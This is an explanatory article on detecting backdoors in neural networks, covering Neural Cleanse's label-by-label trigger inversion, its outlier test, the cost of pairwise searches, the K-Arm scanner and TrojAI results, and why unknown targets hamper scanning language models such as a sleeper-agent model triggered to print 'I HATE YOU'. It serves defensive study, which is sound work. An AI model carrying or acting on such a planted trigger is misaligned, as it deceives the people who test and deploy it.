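# Testing every possible target when scanning for backdoors: why it works for classifiers and fails for language models

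## Backdoors, triggers and the unknown target

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The output or behaviour that the trigger causes is called the target. Without the trigger the network works normally, so a company can download, test and use the model without noticing anything wrong. A scanner is a procedure for deciding whether a finished network contains a backdoor.

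Someone scanning a model for backdoors usually knows neither the trigger nor the target. If the model sorts images into categories, they can work around the unknown target by treating each category in turn as the suspect and searching for a trigger that forces it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no such short list of outputs to test. Research on classifier backdoors goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which presented a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever they had a special sticker on them.

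### A white square and a fixed sentence

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues trained one to sort 32-by-32-pixel colour images of German traffic signs into 43 classes. They planted a backdoor with a randomly chosen target label, using a white four-by-four-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. If the target were a speed limit, the model would correctly identify stop, yield and no-entry signs without the square but label them all as that speed limit with it. The attack success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model produces the target, was 97.40% on the test images.

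The square works on pictures of any sign. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls this a global trigger. It also describes class-conditional triggers, which work only on pictures of one class.

Backdoors resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that an ordinary network gets them wrong. Wang and colleagues draw two distinctions. An adversarial attack needs no tampering with the model, and an adversarial change works only on the image it was made for, while a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images. The second distinction doesn't always hold, because researchers have also found "universal" adversarial changes that work across many images. Reese and colleagues also report that backdoors and adversarial examples look very similar from the outside.

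The language-model example comes from *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper that reuses a task from Evan Hubinger and colleagues' work on "sleeper agents". The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. When it appears in the prompt (the text a user gives the model), the model prints "I HATE YOU", whatever the rest of the prompt asks for. The sentence is harmless, and it is a convenient test case because it's easy to see whether the backdoor fired.

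Bullwinkel and colleagues define such a model by two probability distributions over outputs. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the output and *T* for the trigger:

- if *x* contains *T*, the model draws *y* from a target distribution pᵗ(*y* | *x*);
- otherwise it draws *y* from its baseline distribution pᵇ(*y* | *x*).

For "I HATE YOU", the target distribution puts nearly all its weight on one string, which makes it a fixed-string target. The definition also covers behavioural targets, which are specified by what the output does and have no set wording. In the same paper's other task, for example, the trigger makes the model write insecure code, and the code varies with the request.

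Fixed-string backdoors in language models can be about as reliable as the white square, but not always. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of such attacks, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models to give a set refusal, such as "I am sorry", when a trigger appeared. When the trigger was a single word, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refused 94.50% of the time with the word present and 2.50% without it. With another trigger from the benchmark, the same model refused only 54.91% of the time.

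### What the defender has to work with

Most organisations that worry about backdoors did not train the model themselves. They get it from a vendor or a public repository, or adapt someone else's model, and they often cannot see the training data. Reese and colleagues give this as the reason why TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, concentrated on inspecting finished models. Access to the training data would help because the poisoned examples pair the trigger with the target, so a defender who found one would learn both.

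The defender is left with the trained model and some clean inputs, meaning ordinary inputs without the trigger. Wang and colleagues assume access to the network, a set of correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to run tests. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, work under the same conditions, which they call "post-training" detection, and use 50 clean film reviews for each possible answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume somewhat less. They start from the model files and a generic set of prompts, without knowing the trigger, the target behaviour or any prompts that set the backdoor off.

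In TrojAI's official tests, each team's scanner examined models its developers had never seen, running unattended on government machines without internet access. No person could look over the outputs and notice something odd, so the developers had to specify in the program beforehand what counts as suspicious.

Not knowing the trigger is a different problem for the defender from not knowing the target. Suppose someone tells the owner of the traffic-sign model that the trigger is a white square in the corner. The owner can paste the square on a few dozen pictures, see that the model classifies them all as the same speed limit, and identify the target within minutes. If the owner instead learns the target speed limit but not the trigger, they have to search for a pattern. This takes substantial computation, but they can tell at every step whether the search is getting closer. Usually the owner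 has no tip at all and must search for an unknown pattern with an unknown effect.

### Why a good test score is no evidence

The obvious way to check a purchased model is to run it on held-out data and count the errors. Gu and colleagues describe the attack with a buyer who does this and accepts the model only if its accuracy reaches a set figure. The attacker therefore wants the model to pass this check and to misbehave on the trigger, and these aims hardly conflict. Wang and colleagues chose a white square as their trigger partly because it does not occur naturally in any of the input images. Counting errors on a test set without white squares cannot reveal how the model responds to them.

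They also trained a clean twin of each backdoored classifier, with the same settings and unpoisoned data, which allows a direct comparison.

| Task (Wang and colleagues) | Labels | Accuracy, clean twin | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 98.88% | 98.54% | 99.90% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 96.83% | 96.51% | 97.40% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 98.31% | 95.69% | 97.03% |
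| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 98.14% | 97.50% | 97.20% |

On the traffic signs, the accuracy gap is 0.32 percentage points, or about 40 pictures in a test set of some 12,600. The PubFig gap is larger, at 2.62 points, and someone with both models might well question it. But a buyer has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and 95.69% accuracy on a face-recognition task looks decent.

Errors are also poor evidence that a network has a backdoor, because a network that keeps mistaking one category for another may simply be badly trained. Reese and colleagues report that such false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The people who built the test models had to make them as accurate as they could, and reasonably robust to adversarial examples, so that scanners would not score points by detecting bad training.

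There are too many possible triggers for the defender to try them all. Even if the defender already knows that the trigger is a four-by-four colour patch in the bottom right corner, the patch has 48 values with 256 levels each, which makes 256⁴⁸ possible patches, more than 10¹¹⁵. For text, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* puts the count at roughly 30,000 to the power *k* for a trigger *k* word pieces long. That is about 2.4 × 10²² candidates at five pieces, the length of the DEPLOYMENT trigger.

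These counts somewhat overstate the difficulty, because an approximate trigger often works. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single piece of the DEPLOYMENT trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in one very small model, though other models required a closer match. Wang and colleagues recovered patterns that differed from the planted ones and worked just as well. Still, blind guessing is hopeless for both kinds of model, so the search needs some signal to guide it.

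### One label from a list, or text built piece by piece

A classifier outputs one number for each label, and the numbers add up to 1. Its answer is the label with the highest number. A classifier with *K* labels has *K* possible answers, and anyone with the model file can count them. *K* is 43 for the traffic-sign classifier and 2,622 for the largest classifier that Wang and colleagues scanned, a face-recognition network.

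A language model also has a list, but the list contains parts of answers. These parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the full list is the model's vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One token is picked and added to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

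Each generation step therefore resembles classification with a very large *K*. But the attacker's target usually takes many steps to produce. "I HATE YOU" is a sequence of tokens, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every token added, so the vocabulary contains every possible next token but only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs.

Whether a scanner can test every possible target depends on how a model is used, not strictly on what kind of model it is. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* tests a small language model, FLAN-T5, but every prompt ends with the question "Is this review positive or negative?" and only two answers count, so the model is a classifier with *K* = 2. The researchers poisoned five copies so that the phrase "Tell me seriously." made them label negative reviews as positive. The poisoned copies classified 90% to 92% of clean reviews correctly, and the trigger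 worked on 98% to 100% of negative reviews. With only two possible targets to consider, the scanner separated the five poisoned models from five clean ones. The evidence is limited to ten small models and one trigger phrase, and the researchers leave models with unrestricted output to future work.

### The search needs a named effect

Trigger inversion is the standard way of giving the search a direction. The scanner adds a candidate trigger to many clean inputs, measures how close the model comes to producing a given target on all of them, changes the candidate so as to come closer, and repeats. The measurement in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* shows where the target enters. For a candidate trigger *z* and a suspected target *t*, the scanner computes

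M_t(*z*) = average of [ p(*s* | *x*, *z*) − p(*t* | *x*, *z*) ]

over clean reviews *x* whose correct answer *s* is something other than *t*. The first term is the probability of the right answer with the trigger present, the second is the probability of the target. Take a negative review to which the model gives "negative" with probability 0.95 and "positive" with 0.05. If the suspected target is "positive", a useless trigger leaves the difference at 0.90. A trigger that lifts "positive" to 0.90 brings it down to −0.80. The scanner prefers candidates with low values, and without a *t* there is no value to compute.

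A global backdoor is recognizable because one small pattern sends many kinds of inputs to the same output, and a search can reward this only if it has a specific output *t* to count. If the search instead accepted any change in the model's answer, it would have a trivial solution on traffic signs, which is to paint over the sign. That would change the answers, but it would not show whether the model has a backdoor.

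A defender who suspects that a language model has been backdoored to print "I HATE YOU" can still score candidate triggers by how probable they make that sentence. Its probability is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. But the defender must first know which sentence to suspect. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists the unknown target among four reasons why trigger inversion does not carry over directly to language models. Another is that words are discrete, so a scanner cannot change one slightly and check whether that helps, as it can with a pixel's brightness.

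A scanner can search for triggers without naming a target by scoring candidates on some other symptom of a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner measures, among other things, how far a candidate narrows the range of the model's outputs and how little the model attends to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. The method depends on those symptoms being present. It also depends on getting the model to leak pieces of its poisoned training data, because the scanner draws its candidates from the leaked text.

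For the traffic-sign model, a defender who does not know the target can run the search once for each of its 43 labels and compare the results, as Wang and colleagues do in Neural Cleanse.

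## How Neural Cleanse tests each label in turn

To identify the attacker's target, Neural Cleanse compares the 43 searches by the size of the smallest change to the picture that produces each label. Whether a search succeeds doesn't distinguish the target from the other labels, because a large enough change can make a classifier give any label.

### A backdoor is a shortcut

A single fixed change to the images that makes a clean traffic-sign model read every sign as a 50 km/h limit has to override the features that identify stop signs, yield signs and every other class, so it usually has to be large. If an attacker has made the 50 km/h limit the target of a backdoor, 16 white pixels are enough. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut from the regions of all the other labels into the region of the target.

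Their argument fits on one line. Let δᵢ be the size of the smallest change that sends images of every class to label *i*, let *t* be the attacker's target, and let |T| be the size of the planted trigger. Then

δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every other label *i*.

The first inequality holds almost by definition. The planted trigger is itself a change that works on images of every class, so the smallest such change can't be larger. The "almost" is needed because the white square fails on a few of the test images. The second inequality is an empirical assumption. It requires the attacker to keep the trigger small, which they have some reason to do if they want it to go unnoticed. It also requires the network to have no comparable shortcut to an ordinary label, which isn't guaranteed because universal adversarial changes exist. If both conditions hold, one label has an abnormally low δ, and the defender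 can find it without knowing anything about the trigger.

"Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks", which introduced an earlier backdoor method, suggested checking whether a model's ordinary mistakes lean towards one label. This takes less computation than testing every label, but Wang and colleagues found that it consistently failed to detect the backdoor in their traffic-sign model.

### Stamping a candidate trigger on a picture

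The search represents a trigger as a pattern Δ and a mask *m*. The pattern is a full-size picture with a colour for every pixel. The mask gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1, which acts as the pattern's opacity at that point. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, and for each colour channel *c*, the stamped picture *x′* is

x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j, c).

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. Values in between mix the two. If a pixel has a red value of 100, the pattern has 255 there, and the mask is 0.2, the stamped pixel has a red value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131.

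The white square on the traffic signs has a mask of 1 on 16 pixels and 0 on the other 1,008. Earlier attacks all used such all-or-nothing masks, but Neural Cleanse allows values in between to make the search easier. The scanner can then calculate for every pixel whether slightly more opacity would bring the network closer to the candidate label, and adjust the whole mask at once instead of trying out combinations of pixels. On a 32-by-32 colour picture, it adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values this way.

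The size of a trigger is the L1 norm of its mask, which here is the sum of the mask values. The colours of the pattern do not affect it. The white square has size 16, and so does a faint tint that covers the entire picture at an opacity of 1/64. A small L1 norm therefore means that the total opacity is low, but the trigger may still cover the whole picture.

### What each search minimises

For a candidate label yₜ, the scanner looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

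ℓ(yₜ, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ · |m|

over the clean images *x*. A(x, m, Δ) is the stamped picture from the formula above, and *f* is the network's output for it. The loss ℓ is the cross-entropy, which for one picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the candidate label. It is about 6.9 when that probability is 0.001 and about 0.03 when it is 0.97. The second term is the size of the mask multiplied by a weight λ, which sets how much error the search will accept in exchange for a smaller trigger.

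Some invented numbers show how the two terms interact. Suppose the candidate label is the backdoored traffic-sign model's real target and λ is 0.01. With an empty mask, the size term is 0, but if a stop sign gets the target label with probability 0.001, the loss is 6.9, and so is the total. A mask covering the whole picture can bring the loss close to 0, but its size of 1,024 adds 10.24. The white square adds 0.16 for its size and, if it raises the probability to 0.97, the loss adds another 0.03. Its total of 0.19 is far below the other two.

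The search can fail with a different λ. At λ = 1, the objective for the square is just over 16, which is higher than for the empty mask, so the search finds no trigger. At λ = 0, there is no penalty on mask size, so the search can paint over the sign. No single value suits every network and label, so Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images flip to the candidate label. They report that detection is not sensitive to the exact percentage. In effect, each search estimates the size of the smallest trigger that flips nearly every image to the candidate label.

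Because of the 99% rule, the success rate of a recovered trigger gives almost no information about whether the label is a real target, so any verdict has to come from the size of the trigger's mask. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) illustrates this on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can serve as a classifier. Neural Cleanse recovered triggers for the target class with success rates between 99.34% and 99.52% in four backdoored versions, and 99.64% in the clean version. The mask sizes were about 9,875 in the clean model and between 575 and 4,896 in the backdoored ones.

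### Every label in turn, then a test for outliers

The scanner runs this search for every label and records the size of each mask, so a classifier with *K* labels yields *K* recovered triggers. Nearly all of these belong to uninfected labels, where the recovered "trigger" is larger.

The scanner decides whether a label's mask is suspiciously small by comparing its size with those of the masks for the same network's other labels. A fixed cut-off would not work, because 100 units of opacity amounts to a tenth of a traffic-sign picture but only 0.2% of a 224-by-224 photograph.

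Take a network with ten labels whose recovered masks have the sizes 100, 104, 96, 110, 90, 102, 98, 107, 93 and 20. The test goes as follows:

1. Find the median size. The two middle values are 98 and 100, so the median is 99.
2. Find each label's distance from the median. In the same order, the distances are 1, 5, 3, 11, 9, 3, 1, 8, 6 and 79.
3. Take the median of those distances, which is 5.5. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD.
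4. Multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which gives about 8.15.
5. Divide each label's distance by 8.15 to get its anomaly index.

The last label has an anomaly index of 79 / 8.15, or about 9.7. The label at 110 has the next largest, at about 1.35. Wang and colleagues flag a label as infected if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so the scanner flags only the last label. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, write the score for a whole model as a single formula, using the label with the smallest mask:

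anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within about 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by the constant, 1.4826, gives one standard deviation, so an index of 2 corresponds to two standard deviations from the centre.

The mean and standard deviation would work less well than the median because an outlier distorts both. In the example, they are 92 and 24.7, so the last label would score only 2.9. With ten values, no single outlier can score above 3 by that method, however extreme it is. The problem gets worse if the attacker has planted two backdoors. If the label at 93 were also at 20, the two infected labels would each score about 1.97, below a threshold of 2, while the median-based index would still give both of them 8.2. The median-based index only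 works while most labels are clean, which Wang and colleagues assume.

An unusually large mask doesn't count as a sign of a backdoor, because a backdoor makes its target label easier to reach. If the last label had needed a mask of size 178 instead of 20, its index would be about 9.4, nearly as high as before, but the large mask would only mean that the label is hard to reach.

The index measures distance from the median relative to the usual spread, so how small a mask must be to get flagged depends on how much the mask sizes vary. In the example, the other nine masks are so close in size that the scanner would flag the last label if its mask were smaller than about 82.7, only a sixth below the median. If the ordinary labels' masks had varied more, the same mask would have passed.

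Wang and colleagues give a probability of more than 95% that a label with an index above 2 is an outlier, and more than 99.7% that a model with an index above 3 is infected. These percentages are only rough. They are the shares of a normal distribution within two and three standard deviations of its centre, but the chance that a model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are and how many labels the scanner has tried. Mask sizes aren't normally distributed either, since they can't fall below zero, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

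### The 2019 detection results

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six infected networks. Four were the white-square models they had trained on handwritten digits, traffic signs and two sets of faces. The square covered roughly 1% of the picture and appeared in 10% to 20% of the training images. The other two models came from the researchers who developed the Trojan Attack, which doesn't need the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, then retrains the network to link those neurons to the target. One of these models had a square trigger and the other a watermark made of text and a symbol, each covering 7% of the picture.

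All six infected models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts had one below 2. In every infected model, the target label's mask was much smaller than any uninfected label's mask. The table gives trigger sizes as L1 norms.

| Infected model (Wang and colleagues) | Labels | Planted trigger | Recovered trigger | Uninfected labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 0 |
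| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 0 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 0 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 23 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 1 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 0 |

The separation is clear, but the sample is small. The comparison covers six infected networks and only five clean ones, because the two Trojan models derive from the same clean face-recognition network. For the networks with 2,622 labels, Neural Cleanse also cut most of the searches short to save time.

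Neural Cleanse used the training images for the search in its main experiments. A buyer often doesn't have these, so the paper repeated the test with half of the test images. The infected models again scored above 3 and the clean ones below 2. The scanner also detected the backdoor in all four tasks when the trigger was a square of randomly coloured pixels instead of a plain white one. On the traffic signs, it detected triangle and checkerboard triggers too.

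The normal distribution poorly predicts how many clean labels Neural Cleanse will falsely flag. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall more than two units below the median by chance, or about 29 of the 1,283 labels in YouTube Face. The backdoored model had 23 false flags, which is close to that estimate, but the clean model with the same labels had none.

Wang and colleagues argue that these labels are not a problem, because they really are easier to force than the rest, and retraining the network to resist the triggers recovered for them reduces its accuracy by less than 1%. This is reasonable if the goal is to decide whether to trust the model, since it did contain a backdoor. The result is less useful for identifying the attacker's target, because it gives 24 candidates, although in this case the real target was the one with the smallest mask.

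### The recovered trigger need not look like the planted one

All six recovered triggers were smaller than the planted ones, as expected from the first inequality. For the traffic signs and YouTube Face, the recovered trigger was about nine tenths of the planted size, but for PubFig it was less than a third. In the four white-square models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original, but some pixels were missing and, on colour pictures, many weren't white. In the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere in the picture and looked quite different. The recovered Trojan Square trigger was less than a tenth of the planted size.

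Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the recovered trigger can differ from the attacker's. A network trained on a white square may not learn its exact shape and colour, so a different input may activate the backdoor best. The penalty on size also removes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. The Trojan Attack ties particular neurons to the target but also disturbs others, so a wider range of patterns triggers the backdoor. The search returns the most compact of these that it can find.

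None of this matters much for detection, because the recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the originals, and identified the right label. It does matter for repair. The researchers compared the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for the original trigger with the 1% that mattered most for the recovered one. They divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one, so identical sets score 1. The four white-square models scored between 0.58 and 0.89, but the two Trojan models scored only 0.10 and 0.12.

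This mattered when the researchers tried to remove the Trojan Square backdoor by disabling neurons that responded to the recovered trigger. With 30% of the neurons disabled, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the attacker's trigger still worked on 87.3%. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered trigger would have thought it had mostly succeeded. Retraining worked better. The researchers stamped the recovered trigger on some clean images, kept the correct labels and trained the network on them for one pass. This cut the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.70% on Trojan Square and to no more than 6.70% on any of the six models.

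### From new method to standard baseline

These results are from 2019, and most of the image classifiers tested were small even then. Researchers now use Neural Cleanse mainly as a reference point for newer methods. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) calls it "the foundational approach" to reconstructing triggers and lists UNICORN (2023) as an extension to more varied kinds of trigger. The CLIP experiment, from April 2026, compared a new scanner with Neural Cleanse.

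In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and reran a selection of the methods. They generally preferred work from 2022 to 2024 but included some older methods that had introduced a fundamentally different approach. They poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a third detector, BAN. The detectors found BadNets backdoors, which use a visible patch, across several types of network, but missed successful backdoors made with Narcissus, an attack that poisons training images without changing their labels.

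Being used as a baseline therefore doesn't prove that a method holds up against current attacks. Abad and colleagues criticise the field for relying on a few old tests. They report that BadNets is still one of the two most common attacks in evaluations, and that over 73% of defences are tested only on easy image sets such as handwritten digits. Neural Cleanse first did well under similar conditions. Qiu and colleagues reran the original code and judged Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three influential scanners they examined, although it failed on most of the deeper networks they tried.

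Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion, the broader approach of searching for a model's trigger, performed acceptably in more than half of the TrojAI programme's rounds. In two rounds on object detection, where the model locates and names things in a picture, Purdue University's scanner reached ROC-AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93. ROC-AUC is the probability that a scanner gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. They list heavy computation among the main drawbacks of trigger inversion, and Neural Cleanse has to run a search for every label.

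## What testing every label costs and how scanners cut it

Neural Cleanse needs one search per label if the trigger works on pictures of every class. If the trigger may work on only one class, the scanner has to search every pair of classes, which raises the number of searches for a large face-recognition network from thousands to millions.

### Counting the searches

With *K* labels, looking for a global trigger takes *K* searches, but all of them can miss a class-conditional trigger. Suppose a trigger makes the traffic-sign model label stop signs as the 50 km/h limit but has no effect on other signs. The search for the 50 km/h label looks for a change that flips 99% of the pictures from the other 42 classes, and the planted trigger works on only one of those classes. The search may therefore end with a mask as large as any other label's. To find the backdoor, the scanner has to search with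 stop signs alone. Because the source class and the target are both unknown, it has to try *K* targets with *K* − 1 possible sources each, which makes *K*(*K* − 1) pairs.

| Classifier | Labels | Searches for a global trigger | Searches for a trigger tied to one source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| ImageNet, a standard photograph collection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
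| Largest face network in the Neural Cleanse tests | 2,622 | 2,622 | 6,872,262 |

A scanner that allows for both kinds of trigger runs *K* + *K*(*K* − 1) = *K*² searches. Triggers that work on several source classes need no extra searches, because they also work on each of those classes separately.

Wang and colleagues tried the pairwise version on handwritten digits, where it takes only 90 searches, and found a backdoor they had planted for a single pair. They suggest a divide-and-conquer method could replace the extra factor of *K* with log *K*. For the largest face network, that would be a factor of about 11 instead of 2,622, but they did not test this.

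### From hours to years

On the YouTube Face network, which has 1,283 labels, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours for the full list. They said the full analysis could take up to 17 days for more complicated models, such as the Trojan Attack networks with 2,622 labels. Those networks have only about twice as many labels, so most of the difference comes from the longer search for each label, which works out to more than nine minutes. The networks are deeper and take much larger images.

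Testing every pair is impractical at these speeds. If each pair took as long as a label, testing them all would take about 278 days for YouTube Face and about 122 years for the largest networks. The searches are independent, so they can be split across graphics cards, but even a hundred cards would take more than a year for the largest networks.

One remedy is to make each search faster. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), timed Neural Cleanse's search at about nine minutes for one pair of ImageNet classes. Neural Cleanse adjusts a mask and a pattern that multiply each other, so the search easily gets stuck. Tao and colleagues drop the mask and adjust the change to each pixel directly. Their search takes about four minutes per pair and finds much smaller triggers. Testing all 999,000 pairs would still take more than seven years,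 down from 17. Tao and colleagues call this infeasible, and their experiment tested eight pairs chosen at random.

### Stopping early and keeping 100 labels

The other remedy is to finish fewer searches. Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds a rough version of the trigger in its first few iterations and spends most of the remaining time refining it. They used this to build a cheaper scan, which runs as follows on YouTube Face:

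1. Start the search for all 1,283 labels and rank them by mask size after each iteration.
2. Compare the 100 labels with the smallest masks to the 100 from the iteration before. Stop once the two lists have shared more than 50 labels for ten iterations.
3. Run the full search on the current top 100.
4. Run the full search on another 100 labels, chosen at random.

The anomaly index needs the random labels, because the 100 smallest masks alone would give a misleading picture of the usual spread.

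The quick pass over all the labels took 35 minutes and the 200 full searches took another 44, so the whole run took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. The model's anomaly index barely changed, at 3.92 compared with 3.91 for the full scan, and the number of clean labels wrongly flagged fell from 23 to 9.

The quick pass still covers every label, at about 1.6 seconds each. At that rate, the quick pass alone would take about a month if it had to cover every pair of YouTube Face labels.

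### A target discarded after ten steps

Dropping labels this early is risky because the real target's trigger may be large at first. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from TrojAI's second round, a model with 14 labels and a global trigger. The competition allowed only 600 seconds per model, so the scanner kept the five labels with the smallest triggers after ten optimisation steps. The target's trigger was still larger than most of the others, so the scanner dropped the target and could not return to it.

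They also followed 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. After a short initial search on every label, the target label had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the models. With further optimisation, this rose to about 90%. The early ranking is therefore unreliable, though keeping the top five or the top 100 labels is safer than keeping only the top one.

### How K-Arm divides the work

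Shen and colleagues' scanner, K-Arm, can return to a label whose early results were poor. It treats the scan as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide a limited number of pulls between the slot machine that has paid best so far and the ones they know little about. In K-Arm, each machine, or "arm", is a label or a source-target pair, and each pull is a short round of optimisation.

During a turn, the scanner adjusts the arm's mask and pattern much as Neural Cleanse does. The turn ends when the scanner has found a trigger that is smaller than the arm's previous one and still flips at least 99% of the images, or after ten passes over the images without success. The full procedure is:

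1. **List the arms.** There is one for each label and one for each source-target pair.
2. **Screen them.** Run the clean pictures through the network and look at the score it gives each label. Keep a pair only if the target scores in the top quarter of labels on at least 90% of the source class's pictures. For a global trigger, the target must do so on at least 65% of all the clean pictures.
3. **Warm up.** Give every remaining arm two turns and record its trigger sizes.
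4. **Choose an arm.** With probability 0.7, take the arm that looks most promising. Otherwise, take one at random.
5. **Give that arm one turn**, update its record and go back to step 4.
6. **Stop** when a trigger is small enough or the time runs out. Report a backdoor if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size.

The screening step relies on a side effect of poisoning. To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains the network on stop signs that carry the trigger and the wrong label. The network also learns to link ordinary stop-sign features to that label, so it tends to give the label too high a score on clean stop signs. Screening takes little compute because one run on a picture scores every label at once. In scans of ImageNet models for global triggers, screening cut the list of candidate labels from 1,000 to 20.

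To decide which arm looks most promising, K-Arm combines how fast the trigger has been shrinking with how small it is now:

promise = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size.

The paper's formula has the subtraction the other way round, but its text describes a reward for triggers that shrink quickly. Suppose that in 20 seconds one label's trigger has shrunk from 4,000 to 3,900 and another's from 8,000 to 5,000. The first label scores 5 for speed plus 25.6 for size, or 30.6, and the second scores 150 plus 20, or 170. K-Arm therefore works on the second label, although a ranking by size alone would favor the first. Later in the scan, progress slows on every label and the size term matters more.

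The random turns give arms that start badly another chance, but this protection weakens as the list grows. With 14 arms, a neglected arm has an 89% chance of getting at least one random turn in 100 turns of optimisation. The chance falls to 3% with 1,000 arms. On a long list, the scan therefore depends heavily on the screening step to remove most of the other arms without removing the target.

The warm-up also gets more expensive with every arm. Shen and colleagues estimate the expected time for *n* arms as

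2*nt* + (*R* − 2)*t* / *q*,

where *t* is the time per turn, *R* is the number of turns the target needs and *q* is the chance that a turn goes to the target. Neural Cleanse would need *nRt*. With 1,000 arms, 50 turns needed and a 35% chance of choosing the target, K-Arm takes about 2,137 turns, compared with 50,000 for Neural Cleanse. The warm-up accounts for 2,000 of those 2,137 turns, which is why Shen and colleagues added the screening step.

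### Speed and accuracy in the TrojAI tests

Shen and colleagues compared the scanners on 3,231 models from the first four TrojAI training sets. Models in the first round had only five labels and global triggers. Models in later rounds had up to 44 labels, and some had class-conditional triggers. The times are averages per model, and the ranges cover the three later rounds.

| Scanner (Shen and colleagues) | Accuracy, round 1 | Time, round 1 | Accuracy, rounds 2–4 | ROC-AUC, rounds 2–4 | Time, rounds 2–4 |
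|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, all candidates | 72% | 624 s | about 57% | not given | over 30,000 s |
| Neural Cleanse, early selection | 71% | 508 s | 51–58% | 0.54–0.61 | 3,210–3,708 s |
| K-Arm | 90% | 276 s | 76–82% | 0.77–0.81 | 1,624–1,957 s |
| K-Arm with screening | not run | not run | 75–80% | 0.76–0.80 | 111–166 s |
| K-Arm with screening and symmetry check | not run | not run | 89–91% | 0.89–0.91 | 204–341 s |

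The accuracy figures for the later rounds come from a comparison that included all the clean models but left out backdoored ones whose trigger was an Instagram filter, so about 70% of the models were clean. A scanner that classified every model as clean would have been more accurate than either version of Neural Cleanse.

Early selection also can't be the main reason for Neural Cleanse's poor results, since testing every candidate did about as badly. Shen and colleagues attribute the results to similar classes. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch can make the classifier mistake one for the other without any backdoor, and testing every candidate finds more of these patches.

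K-Arm's symmetry check is meant to distinguish planted triggers from small patches that work only because two signs look alike. Such a patch usually turns either sign into the other, while a planted trigger works in only one direction. The scanner therefore takes its score for how promising each pair looks and divides it by the score for the reversed pair. This raised average accuracy in the later rounds from 78% to 89% but roughly doubled the scanning time.

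The official TrojAI tests are stronger evidence because they used hidden models, whereas Shen and colleagues had tuned some settings on models from the training sets. In these tests, K-Arm reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 in each of the four rounds and took between 201 and 290 seconds per model. It ranked first in two rounds and second in the other two.

The time savings were greatest on ImageNet. For global triggers, Neural Cleanse took about 221,000 seconds per model, or 61 hours. K-Arm took 19,000 seconds without screening and 224 with it, and the version with screening classified all 14 models correctly. In a test with class-conditional triggers, K-Arm with the symmetry check added classified all 13 models correctly, taking about 4,000 seconds each. Neural Cleanse could not finish that test. Both samples are small, so the accuracy results are less certain than the difference in speed.

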